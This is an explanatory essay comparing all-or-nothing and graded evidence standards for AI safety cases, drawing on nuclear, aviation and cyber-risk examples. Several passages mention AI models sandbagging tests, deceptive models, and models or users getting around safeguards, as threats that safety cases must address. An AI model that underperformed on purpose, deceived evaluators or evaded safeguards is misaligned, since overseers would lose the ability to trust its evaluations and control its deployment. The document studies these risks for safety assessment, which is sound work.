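# Graded versus all-or-nothing evidence standards in AI safety cases

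## What a safety case must show, and what can be missing from it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The company that built the system usually writes it ahead of a large decision, such as whether to start up a reactor or release an AI model. An independent reviewer then examines it, and a regulator or a board of directors decides. A folder of test results does not amount to a safety case, because the author also has to explain why those results are enough. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts: the objectives that the system must meet to count as safe enough, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose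 models.)

Some of the evidence is nearly always missing, because a test cost too much, a result was ambiguous, or nobody knows how to measure the relevant property. A reviewer can then reject the case, or can lower their confidence in it by an amount they can justify and decide based on the confidence that remains. Engineers, regulators and AI researchers disagree about which approach is right.

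### Origins in British industry

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal safety case to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries followed, mostly after disasters. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) tells this history from the regulator's side. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people in 1974. An accident at Seveso in Italy two years later led to a European directive, and from 1984 British manufacturers who handled dangerous substances had to write safety reports. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases only after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 men in 1988 and Lord Cullen's public inquiry endorsed the idea. *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992) reports on the drafting of the regulations that followed. Railway operators came under a similar duty in 1994, and the Ministry of Defence uses safety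 cases for military software.

Wilkinson remarked that few if any safety cases are complete in practice. Wilkinson was referring more to possible improvements to the plant than to gaps in the evidence, but the remark shows that regulators were used to accepting a case along with an agreed programme of further work.

AI researchers took up the idea in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) set out an early framework in March. The AI Security Institute, a British government body then named the AI Safety Institute, announced its safety-case research in August and published a first template in November. According to the institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, Google DeepMind had by then proposed safety cases for its future systems, and Anthropic had named safety-case methods as an inspiration for its safety policy.

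Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" more than the method behind it. In older industries, a safety case develops alongside the design and continues until the system is decommissioned, while AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a model that already exists. A developer who starts writing that late can no longer collect some of the evidence about earlier choices.

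### The cyber-misuse case

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents an inability argument about hacking, in which the developer argues that the model lacks the skill to do serious harm even with every safeguard removed. The top-level claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer supports this with two subclaims: that the system would not make attackers more capable of conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks, meaning attacks unlike any known before.

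For conventional attacks, the developer works down from the subclaim to something testable. Analysts describe harm scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one scenario, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The concern is "uplift", meaning that the model would let this person perform like a cybersecurity apprentice. Evaluators cannot test this on a real power grid, so they use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must hack a practice system to retrieve a hidden string. If the model scores no higher than an apprentice would, the developer infers that it could not raise the non-expert to that level. Evaluators must cover at least the easiest harmful scenarios, on the reasoning that a model that fails at those is unlikely to manage harder ones.

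Each inference in that chain needs a side condition, a further fact without which the step fails. The exercises have to predict skill at real break-ins. The list of harmful scenarios has to be complete enough. The evaluators must have drawn out the model's full ability with good prompts, tools and extra training, and the model must not have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues suggest supporting many of these conditions with expert opinion, experiments and outside review, but they assume several others without support. One of these assumptions, that the two subclaims cover all attacks, is harmless because every attack is by definition either conventional or novel. But the argument also depends on their assumption that inadequate effort by the testers and sandbagging are the only important ways a test can understate a model's ability, and they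 offer no evidence for this.

Developers cannot test for novel attacks this way, because nobody knows what to test for. Goemans and colleagues instead offer evidence that the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, will revise the safety case if one appears, and can take the model offline quickly. Feakins and colleagues criticise this part because it attaches the evidence directly to the claim, with no argument to explain how one supports the other. The objection is fair, because good monitoring mostly limits how long a novel attack goes on and does not make one impossible.

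*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives one possible argument, with invented figures. The developer claims that it could detect a novel kind of attack and shut the model down within seven days. This follows from time limits on three separate activities only under a side condition, which is that the activities run one after another without delay. The paper then adds a defeater, a specific reason to doubt some part of the argument. In this case, it is evidence that the company would not follow its own emergency protocol under pressure.

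In the cyber case, a defeater might contradict a claim outright (a novice did break into a network with the model's help) or discredit a piece of evidence (someone ran the test wrongly). It might also break the inference from the evidence to the claim (the score is accurate, but evaluators under commercial pressure picked exercises that the model does badly on). A developer who cannot remove a defeater may knowingly accept it and leave it in the case as a residual doubt.

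Developers can no longer use the inability argument for the strongest models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the company's Astra model "Critical", a level of cyber capability at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards before release. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two versions of the model, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into a hardened simulated network in every completed run. The developer of such a model has to make what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, that the model could do the harm but safeguards prevent it. This argument has the same structure of claims, side conditions and defeaters, and it still needs some claims about inability, for instance that neither users nor the model itself can get around the safeguards.

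### Risk and confidence

The top-level claim of the cyber case is about risk, and a reader may also be unsure whether that claim is true. Barrett and colleagues separate the risk from confidence in the claim with the example of a weather forecaster who expects sun all day tomorrow. Past records show that such forecasts are wrong one time in twenty, so the forecaster could add a confidence of 95%, which describes the reliability of the forecasting rather than the weather. Buhl and colleagues give a sample safety case objective under which risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million. That threshold is part of the claim, and confidence is how sure a reviewer should be that the system stays below it.

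The analogy fails in one respect, because a forecaster can check predictions against years of outcomes, while nobody has a comparable record of AI safety cases that turned out right or wrong. 95% confidence in a safety case would therefore be somebody's judgement.

The two quantities combine, sometimes with a surprising result. Clymer and colleagues use 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over a period of deployment. Suppose a developer claims to meet that threshold and a reviewer has 95% confidence in the claim. Suppose also that if the claim is false, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The overall chance is then as much as

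0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%

This is six times the threshold, and most of it comes from the 5% of doubt. The 10% is invented, and a smaller figure would shrink the effect. Still, doubt about an argument can outweigh the risk stated in it, and a reviewer who looks only at the stated risk will miss that doubt. Developers can to some extent trade a lower stated risk for greater confidence in the argument, or the reverse. Barrett and colleagues point out that a bold claim, such as that there is no cyber risk, may warrant less confidence than a modest one, such as that the probability of damage above a given sum is below a given limit.

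### How strong, how strong it must be, and who loses

Disputes about missing evidence often mix up three questions: how strong the evidence is, how strong it has to be, and who loses if it falls short. The first is a factual question that evaluators can investigate. The second is a policy choice, and the required strength should rise with the stakes. Barrett and colleagues want more confidence for systems that could do more harm, and Clymer and colleagues would tolerate only very low probabilities for the worst outcomes.

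In the safety-case tradition, the developer loses if the case for safety is not convincing. Buhl and colleagues presume a system unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise, and Wilkinson describes a regulator who may prohibit an activity if the case for it has serious shortcomings. Lawyers call this kind of rule the burden of proof, and they call the strength required of the case the standard of proof.

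Someone can therefore put the burden of proof on the developer without claiming that every gap in the evidence defeats the safety case. The presumption determines what happens when the evidence is weaker than required, but whether one missing test makes it too weak depends on the test.

A yes-or-no decision can rest on graded evidence. Someone who hears there is a 30% chance of rain still either takes an umbrella or leaves it at home. Goemans and colleagues wrote their claims in binary form, but they expect that developers would hold such claims with varying confidence in practice. They suggest assigning a probability to each claim and using these to calculate the probability of the top-level claim. A board could then release a model only if that probability exceeded some minimum. It could also choose a narrower release, to a few trusted users, and ask for a safety case for that instead.

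### Four ways for evidence to be missing

What a reviewer may infer from a gap, and what would close it, depends on why the evidence is missing.

Some evidence could be gathered, but nobody has done so. The direct way to learn whether a model helps novices attack computers is to give it to novices and compare their results with those of people who have only a search engine. These trials are expensive and hard to make realistic, since volunteers lack a real attacker's motives. Goemans and colleagues concede that the shortage of reliable data from such trials makes an inability case less credible.

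Other evidence is missing because whoever holds it does not share it. Governments may know of attack methods that they keep secret for national security reasons, so even a careful developer could omit them from its list of scenarios. States may also hold private collections of software flaws, which they could use in training to draw more skill out of a model than its evaluators did. In both examples, outsiders hold the missing evidence. A developer that hid a test result from its regulator would leave the same gap in the safety case, but would give the regulator much more reason for suspicion.

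Evidence can also be inconclusive. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that preliminary evaluations and expert assessments of Astra left the company unable to rule out Critical capability. Roughly, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. After more tests, it concluded on 1 September that Astra did reach that level. The uncertainty was resolved in under four weeks, but one case cannot show whether further testing usually confirms the more dangerous possibility.

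Finally, some evidence is impossible to obtain at present, such as evidence about the novel attacks in the cyber case. Monitoring does not fully fill this gap. As Barrett and colleagues noticed, any remaining doubt about the monitoring needs its own risk assessment, and experts struggle to assess the risk of an attack that nobody can yet describe. AI probably has more such gaps than aviation or nuclear power, for reasons that Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Engineers build an aircraft to a specification and understand how its components behave, whereas developers discover what an AI model can do after training it and often have to judge it against human or automated performance that nobody ever certified. A company that builds on another firm's model may also find that the model has changed without notice.

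Suppose a developer submits the cyber case without the trials on human novices that the reviewer required. Under an all-or-nothing standard, the whole case fails, however good the other evidence is. Under a graded standard, the reviewer lowers their confidence in the case according to how much the trials would have revealed, then decides based on the confidence that remains. Under a soundness-first standard, the developer must close the gap or justify accepting it as negligible before anyone calculates a confidence figure.

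## The view that a missing piece of evidence disqualifies the case

Supporters of the all-or-nothing standard can draw on an established practice in aviation and on a proposal for regulating AI, *Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024). The proposal would require the developer of a high-risk AI system to show a regulator that its activities keep certain risks below set limits, even if nobody has found anything wrong with the system. Wasil and colleagues write that risk management should "go beyond a mere absence of clear evidence of danger".

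Under the alternative, outside evaluators look for dangers, and the developer may proceed if they find none. A missing test then helps the developer because it cannot reveal a problem, whereas under affirmative safety it leaves the developer with less evidence of safety.

The proposal's risk limits are stricter than its burden of proof. The regulator would choose categories of risk and set a limit for each. Wasil and colleagues give eight categories as examples, including AI-enabled biological weapons (a chance of 1 in 100,000) and an unexpected economic shock (1 in 1,000), but they give no time period for these figures. A developer would have to meet every limit, so a wide margin on economic shock could not offset a failure on biological weapons. That requirement is all-or-nothing, but the assessment within each category is graded, because the regulator would have to estimate a probability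 from evidence of varying strength.

The proposal also treats poor understanding as a risk in itself. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, which broke up in 1986 after seals in a booster rocket failed. Seals had eroded on earlier flights without causing an accident, but Feynman argued that this did not guarantee that the next flight would be safe unless engineers completely understood the erosion. For AI, the paper suggests a test in which a developer receives perhaps 100 models, an unknown number of them deceptive. All the models behave identically on the chosen inputs, so the developer has to find the deceptive ones by examining their internal workings.

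Aviation regulators apply something closer to the pure rule. DO-178C, an industry standard for aircraft software, sorts software into levels according to how bad a failure would be. Rushby (2017) counts 71 objectives for Level A, the most critical, 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. At Level A, 33 of the objectives also require independence, meaning that someone other than the author checks the work. According to *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), guidance from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, a company using the standard "should satisfy all of the objectives associated with the software level". The company may propose another way to show that its software is safe, but if it chooses DO-178C, it must follow the standard in all applicable respects. It cannot make up for a missed objective by meeting the other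 70 well.

### Why one gap might be enough

The simplest argument for the rule is logical. The top-level claim of a safety case usually needs all of its subclaims to be true. In the cyber case, a developer who supports the subclaim about conventional attacks but not the one about novel attacks has not supported the conclusion, much as a proof with a missing step proves nothing. Probability theory has a weaker version of the same point. If a conclusion needs all of the claims A₁ to Aₙ, then

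P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) ≤ the smallest of P(A₁), P(A₂), …, P(Aₙ)

A reviewer who is 95% sure about conventional attacks and 60% sure about novel ones can be at most 60% sure of the top-level claim, and better evidence about conventional attacks will not raise that limit.

The logical argument establishes that the developer has not demonstrated safety, but an unsupported claim can still be likely. A reviewer who has seen capture-the-flag results but no trials with human novices might think the model probably gives novices little help. The argument therefore doesn't settle whether a regulator should apply the all-or-nothing standard and insist on a demonstration.

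Another argument for this view is that evidence about one hazard cannot substitute for evidence about another. Evidence that a model cannot hack a power grid, for example, does not show whether it can help someone grow a pathogen. But when two tests address the same hazard, a good result on one may compensate for the absence of the other. A reviewer should therefore be much less forgiving of a hazard that nobody examined than of a missing test for a hazard that other tests cover. This argument does not justify a rule that rejects a case for both kinds of gap, because it supports strictness only about the first.

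The remaining argument is that a company's staff have less to argue about when a rule requires a test than when it sets a confidence threshold. A company that has spent heavily on a model wants to release it, and its staff know what score they need. Under a threshold, they can argue over whether a missing test deserves a deduction of five points or ten. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) cites the Challenger disaster as a warning. Engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather, while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. The example shows managers misusing numbers, but it doesn't show that they would have obeyed a fixed rule. A company can also waive a requirement that it wrote itself, so the argument works best for requirements that an outside regulator enforces.

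### The NASA study of confidence scores

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) provides the best evidence against trusting a single score. The two NASA researchers collected twelve techniques, from fifteen papers, for calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves. Five used Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of linked claims in which the probability of each claim depends on the claims beneath it. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or its relatives, which separately record how much the evidence supports a claim, how much it counts against it, and how much remains uncertain. One used weighted averages.

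For each technique, Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the proposers' example and then changed it to see whether the answer still made sense. They kept the original weights and rules where they could, so that nobody could blame a bad result on their settings. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. They could not test the other three this way, because two came without a reproducible example and they found the third's example unsuitable.

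In six of the nine, good evidence for some claims could hide missing or contrary evidence. The fullest illustration uses a Dempster–Shafer technique by Ayoub and three co-authors. An analyst gives each piece of evidence scores for sufficiency, insufficiency and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Graydon and Holloway imagined a system with 21 hazards. For 20 of them, the developer offers a computer-checked proof that the design eliminates the hazard, and each proof has a sufficiency of 0.8. For the last hazard, testing and an analysis of possible faults together give 0.815. The technique averages the hazards with equal weights:

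(20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21 ≈ 0.801

Now suppose that someone entered the wrong premises into the proof software for hazard 20, so the proof does not show what the developer thinks it shows. The sufficiency of that evidence falls to 0.05, and the overall score becomes

(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 ≈ 0.765

The case still passes. Ayoub and colleagues set no exact pass mark, but they rejected one argument because its uncertainty was very high relative to its sufficiency, and here the uncertainty is only 0.096. The drop is small because the score is averaged across hazards. Losing the proof lowers the score by 0.75 divided by the number of hazards, so a developer who lists more hazards loses less for each failure. With 100 hazards, the drop would be less than 0.01.

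Contrary evidence can similarly have little effect on the overall score. In another version, every proof is sound, but operating records show that hazard 21 occurs far more often than the safety case allows. The score for that hazard drops from 0.815 to 0.326, yet the overall score is still 0.777. A regulator who looked only at the overall score would approve the system even though its own records show that the hazard is out of control.

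Graydon and Holloway then returned to the faulty proof and merged the first 19 hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence. They report that the score falls from 0.765 to 0.079 and that the case now fails. The 0.079 looks like an arithmetic slip. Three hazards remain after the merger, and the technique's own formula gives

(0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 3 ≈ 0.555

The published figure comes from dividing by 21 instead of 3. Dividing by 3, which is correct, gives an uncertainty of about 0.075, and the case would probably still pass. The criticism still holds in a weaker form, since redrawing the boundaries between hazards should not change a score by 0.21. Bloomfield and Rushby, who would calculate confidence only after checking that an argument is sound, call this kind of example contrived.

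Some of the other failures were specific to one technique. A belief-network pattern recorded the frequency of failures separately from their severity, so it could not distinguish two systems even when one was vastly more dangerous. In another technique, doubt about whether the list of hazards was complete had little effect on the result. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. That flaw would matter a great deal for AI, where one of the hardest side conditions to establish is that the list of harmful scenarios is complete.

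The proposers offered empirical support for only two of the techniques. One had an experiment with 31 master's students, but the researchers used the students' answers both to tune the technique and to assess it. The other had a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate, but the survey did not test whether it did. Practitioners seem to share the doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, found scepticism that anyone could reduce a nuanced assessment to a number.

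Graydon and Holloway criticise quantification but do not propose the all-or-nothing rule in its place. They conclude that nobody should rely on quantification to approve a critical system without strong evidence that the results are trustworthy. When a test fails, they want engineers to investigate the cause before deciding whether to overlook the failure. They accept that leaving a flaw alone may sometimes be wise, because fixing it could introduce something worse. An all-or-nothing rule would forbid that choice whenever the failed test was a required item.

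### Multiplying instead of averaging

The 21-hazard example mostly counts against averaging. *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) counts a system as safe only if its developer has adequately dealt with every hazard, so confidence in the separate claims multiplies. In a version of the NASA example with 20 hazards, the model gave at least 0.56 confidence in the top-level claim with all the evidence in place, but 0.057 without the evidence for one hazard. With two hazards, one of them lacking evidence, confidence was 0.08, so merging hazards made little difference.

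A graded method can therefore treat a single gap as severely as supporters of the all-or-nothing standard want. This weakens any argument for that standard based on the NASA study, because a reviewer can prevent good evidence from hiding a gap while still using numbers.

One drawback of multiplication is that each added hazard lowers the score. In this model, a complete case with two hazards scored 0.81, and adding 18 more well-evidenced hazards lowered the score to 0.56, or by about 2% per hazard. A thorough developer who lists many hazards may therefore score worse than a careless one who lists few. Nešić and colleagues reply that the pass mark should depend on the system's complexity, but they leave the method for setting it to future work.

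The severity of the penalty also depends on a number they chose by hand. Following the NASA example, they set confidence in the claim with missing evidence at 0.1. A reviewer who thought the hazard had an even chance of being under control would enter 0.5 and get a result just under 0.3. Supporters of fixed requirements can fairly say that commercial pressure would influence the choice of this number.

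### Every real case has gaps

If any missing piece of evidence disqualified a safety case, regulators would approve almost nothing. Feakins and colleagues point out that some risk always remains in a safety-critical system, and whoever is responsible for the system must decide whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. British safety law uses the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", under which an operator may stop reducing risk when further improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. The principle concerns remaining risk, but someone must also decide when to stop gathering evidence, since another test is always possible.

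The objection is stronger for AI. Wasil and colleagues conceded in 2024 that research on the internal workings of models had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case, and that formal guarantees for frontier systems were rare. A regulator who had required such evidence then would in effect have banned frontier AI, including any safe systems.

Supporters can respond by accepting the ban, on the grounds that nobody should build a system that could kill thousands of people until someone can show that it is safe. This position is coherent, but it depends on a judgement about the stakes that people who think the danger is smaller will not share. Alternatively, supporters can limit the rule to a short list of essential items and let reviewers use their judgement about everything else.

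Aviation regulators have settled on something like the second reply. The FAA's *AC 20-189* (2022) and its EU counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020), explain how to manage "open problem reports", which are records of known problems that a company has not resolved by the time of approval. This guidance would be unnecessary if every known problem blocked approval. The FAA guidance on reusing older software makes a similar distinction. A company must correct known deficiencies in its development process before it reuses the software, while for open problems in the software that might affect safety, it must establish plans to resolve them.

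So aviation is strict about whether a company has done the required work and more flexible about the results. An AI regulator could copy this. In the cyber case, the developer would have to run the trials with human novices and could not substitute other evidence. If the results were ambiguous, reviewers would weigh them with everything else. This approach keeps much of the protection against commercial pressure, since the developer cannot avoid an awkward test by arguing that it would add little. It does not help with evidence that nobody yet knows how to collect, such as tests for novel attacks.

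### Choosing the list, and satisfying it

A fixed list moves judgement to an earlier stage, when someone decides what goes on it. Feakins and colleagues ask who should decide which hazards count for AI, where no agreed standards yet exist. The early framework by Clymer and colleagues, for example, covers only catastrophes on the scale of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A model that flattered its users and reinforced their delusions could harm many people and still fall outside that definition. An all-or-nothing rule rejects a case only for gaps in the listed evidence, so a developer could pass without addressing a hazard that nobody listed.

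DO-178C also contains a graded judgement about how much assurance each level of danger deserves. At least 45 of the objectives that Level A software must meet do not apply at Level D, which is sensible because a failure there would do less harm. Rushby argues that engineers need some idea of what they lose at the lower levels and a measure of how much, and he takes this as a reason to try to quantify confidence.

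A regulator who writes the list of required evidence before seeing a particular model cannot adjust it to suit the results, and the same list binds every company. People can also criticise a published list more easily than a reviewer's private weighting. These advantages shrink as the technology changes, because a list that was reasonable for last year's models may omit the main danger of this year's.

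Britain moved towards safety cases partly because of this problem. As Graydon and Holloway recount, a British committee on workplace safety found in the 1970s that detailed rules had encouraged "compliance without thought", and that many were out of date before or shortly after they took effect. For similar reasons, Feakins and colleagues object to a suggestion that regulators eventually turn AI safety arguments into hard standards, although they would welcome industry standards for particular hazards.

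One of the NASA counterexamples shows that a record can meet every criterion without being reliable. A technique in the study assesses a company's hazard record with four questions, including whether someone independent checked it, whether staff attended the relevant workshops, and whether information exists about their competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers whom everyone knows to be incompetent. One compiles the record and the other checks it, both have attended training, and the company has plenty of information showing their incompetence, so the record gets top marks. The technique is graded, but a pass-or-fail checklist with the same questions would have the same flaw.

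A supporter of mandatory requirements can answer that meeting them is necessary for approval but not sufficient, so the regulator could still reject a case that satisfies every one. Writing the requirements as objectives also helps. According to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, standards based on objectives specify what a developer has to achieve and leave the method open. A developer could satisfy "run a trial with novices" with a small and careless trial, but would find it harder to satisfy "show that novices gain no meaningful help". Someone would then have to judge whether the developer had shown this, and the evidence could be anywhere from weak to overwhelming.

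## The view that evidence should be weighed by degree

Supporters of the graded standard treat approval as a decision under uncertainty. A reviewer who insists on complete evidence may hold back a safe system, and one who accepts less may approve a dangerous one. The reviewer therefore needs to consider how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous, L the loss from releasing a dangerous system, and B the benefit lost by holding back a safe one. The expected cost of release is pL, and the expected cost of holding back is (1 − p)B. Release has the lower expected cost when

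p < B / (B + L)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the limit is 50%. If L is 999 times B, the limit is 0.1%. A graded standard can therefore be very strict. With a limit of 0.1%, a single missing test blocks release if, without it, the reviewer thinks there is a 0.2% chance that the system is dangerous.

The limit is stricter still when holding a system back only delays its release, as is often the case. Suppose that a missing trial would take a month and would reliably show whether the system is dangerous, and that a month's delay would forfeit one-fiftieth of B. The limit for releasing without the trial falls to about 2 in 100,000, so the reviewer should nearly always wait. Supporters of mandatory tests are therefore partly right under this formula, because it also justifies insisting on a test that is informative and causes little delay. But if nobody knows how to run the missing test,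 waiting may forfeit all of B, and the limit returns to 0.1%.

The result depends on who chooses L and B. A company receives much of the benefit from releasing its model, while strangers would bear most of the harm. A company that set L at nine times B would release the model at any p below 10%. Supporters of a graded standard therefore have good reason to want a regulator to set the limit before anyone sees the results.

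### How nuclear engineers estimate risk

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the chance of accidents that had almost never happened. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, divides an accident into smaller events whose probabilities are easier to estimate. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 made the first large-scale use of two kinds of diagram for this purpose.

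An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a power cut at a plant, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with a failure and works back to the broken parts, human errors and outside events that could cause it. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur to produce the failure, and an OR gate joins causes that can each produce it alone. Engineers can use fault trees to estimate the probabilities on the branches of an event tree.

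Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses outside power once in 100 years. It has two backup generators, and each fails to start 3% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail with probability 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009. Contaminated fuel would stop both at once, with probability 0.0001, so the plant has no generator about once in 1,000 power cuts. If the last cooling system then fails once in 100 times, the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core by this route is

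0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1 in 10 million

Engineers repeat this calculation for other routes and add the results. It also shows them what to fix. If the chance of contaminated fuel were 1%, the risk would be about eleven times higher, and a third generator on the same fuel would barely reduce it.

Regulators can compare such estimates with a numerical goal. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that its neighbours already face. In aviation, the FAA requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025). Aviation combines this limit with mandatory work, because the FAA also expects companies that follow DO-178C to satisfy every applicable objective.

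### Adapting the method to AI

Classical risk assessment assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption a poor fit for language models used in open-ended settings. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) add that nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, the way engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

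Their solution is to ask for less precision. Assessors trace paths from a model's abilities to harm in society, and work backwards from the harm. They place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and write down their evidence and assumptions. A reviewer who disputes an assumption can then see which estimates depend on it.

Jackson and colleagues compare two newer proposals, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. One follows particular attacks step by step and estimates the damage. The other uses a Bayesian network, which can include defences as well as threats, to estimate the chance of crossing a limit that would trigger a pause or an audit. They found no consensus on best practice. They see risk models as a supplement to safety cases, because a developer can cite a model's estimates as evidence for a claim.

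To assess the risk that people lose control of an AI system, some researchers prefer methods that do not depend on assigning probabilities to a sequence of steps. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considered assigning such probabilities but chose two methods that do not require them. One identifies unsafe actions within the system of people and technology that is supposed to keep control. The other identifies danger that builds up through ordinary variation in how people work, without any single failure.

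A risk estimate settles a decision only if someone has set an acceptable level of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines such thresholds by the likelihood and severity of harm, and does not propose them as the only test for approval. Developers do not always specify an acceptable likelihood. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 10% on how well it quantified its risk tolerance. The framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no acceptable probability for it.

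### A model of ransomware attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine step-by-step models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. One concerns criminal gangs of about ten people who break into small companies through a flaw in a public website, steal data, encrypt the companies' files and demand a ransom.

The researchers first estimated the yearly damage without AI. Of about 700 groups that carry out ransomware attacks, they judged that roughly 200 had the right size and skill. They estimated that 40% of these groups attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw, which left about ten groups. For the number of attacks per group per year, three lines of reasoning gave 150, 350 and 400, and the researchers chose 200, giving most weight to the first.

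Next they divided the attack into steps, using a standard catalogue of hacking tactics called MITRE ATT&CK. They treated the two preparatory steps as certain to succeed and estimated the chance of success at each later step, given success so far:

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Finding the important systems | 85% |
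| Spreading to other machines | 65% |
| Gathering data | 90% |
| Keeping contact with the malware | 90% |
| Sending the data out | 85% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% |

The product is 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, so the yearly damage is

10 gangs × 200 attacks × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

The researchers added AI to the model using two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. They asked experts what each uncertain number in the model would become if criminals had an AI system that could solve tests up to a given difficulty. Nine human experts answered for this scenario, discussed their answers, and then gave final ones. Because this process takes weeks or months, the researchers also had a language model answer as five imaginary experts. They then recalculated the damage 100,000 times, each time drawing random values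 from the ranges given.

For the best AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' answers gave a most likely figure of $103 million a year, with 90% of results between $9 million and $1.7 billion. For an AI that could solve all the tests, the most likely figure was $196 million, with 90% of results between $30 million and $2.9 billion. The human experts expected much larger increases, in some comparisons more than ten times larger. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

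That advice is sensible because the top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom, so a regulator with a limit of $50 million or $500 million could not tell whether the true figure exceeds it. A graded method can also hide a gap in the evidence, as this model does. Neither set of tests measures skill at negotiating a ransom, so the researchers used Cybench, partly because its cryptography tasks indicate how well an AI could help encrypt files. The simulated experts put the chance that a victim pays between 12% and 63%, a range not much wider than the 15% to 50% estimated without AI. Someone who read only the total would not learn that this step had almost no relevant evidence. A checklist that required a test for every step would have exposed the gap.

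### Doubt about the argument itself

A small doubt about a safety case can outweigh the risk stated in it, as in the earlier example with a threshold of 0.1%. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general formula. If P is confidence in the argument, R1 the risk if it is right and R2 the risk if it is wrong, the overall risk is

R = P × R1 + (1 − P) × R2

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. They consider a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw optimistic. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received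 the scrutiny given to papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

Suppose that in an AI safety case R1 is one in a million, R2 is one in 100 and P is 95%. The overall risk is about 5 in 10,000, and almost all of it comes from the 5% chance that R2 applies. Reducing R1 further would barely lower the overall risk. To bring it down to 1 in 100,000, the developer would need to raise P to about 99.91%.

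Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, correcting nearly any error would raise it, because it has almost no room to fall. This is their reply to the possible objection that uncertainty could also mean the risk is lower than stated.

A developer can reduce the doubt by adding a second, independent argument. If two arguments each warrant 95% confidence and either would be enough on its own, the probability that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, and the overall risk in the AI example falls to about 2.6 in 100,000. A third such argument would bring the risk below 1 in 100,000. But AI safety arguments often share assumptions. If a model deliberately underperforms whenever it recognises a test, every argument that relies on its test scores may fail together.

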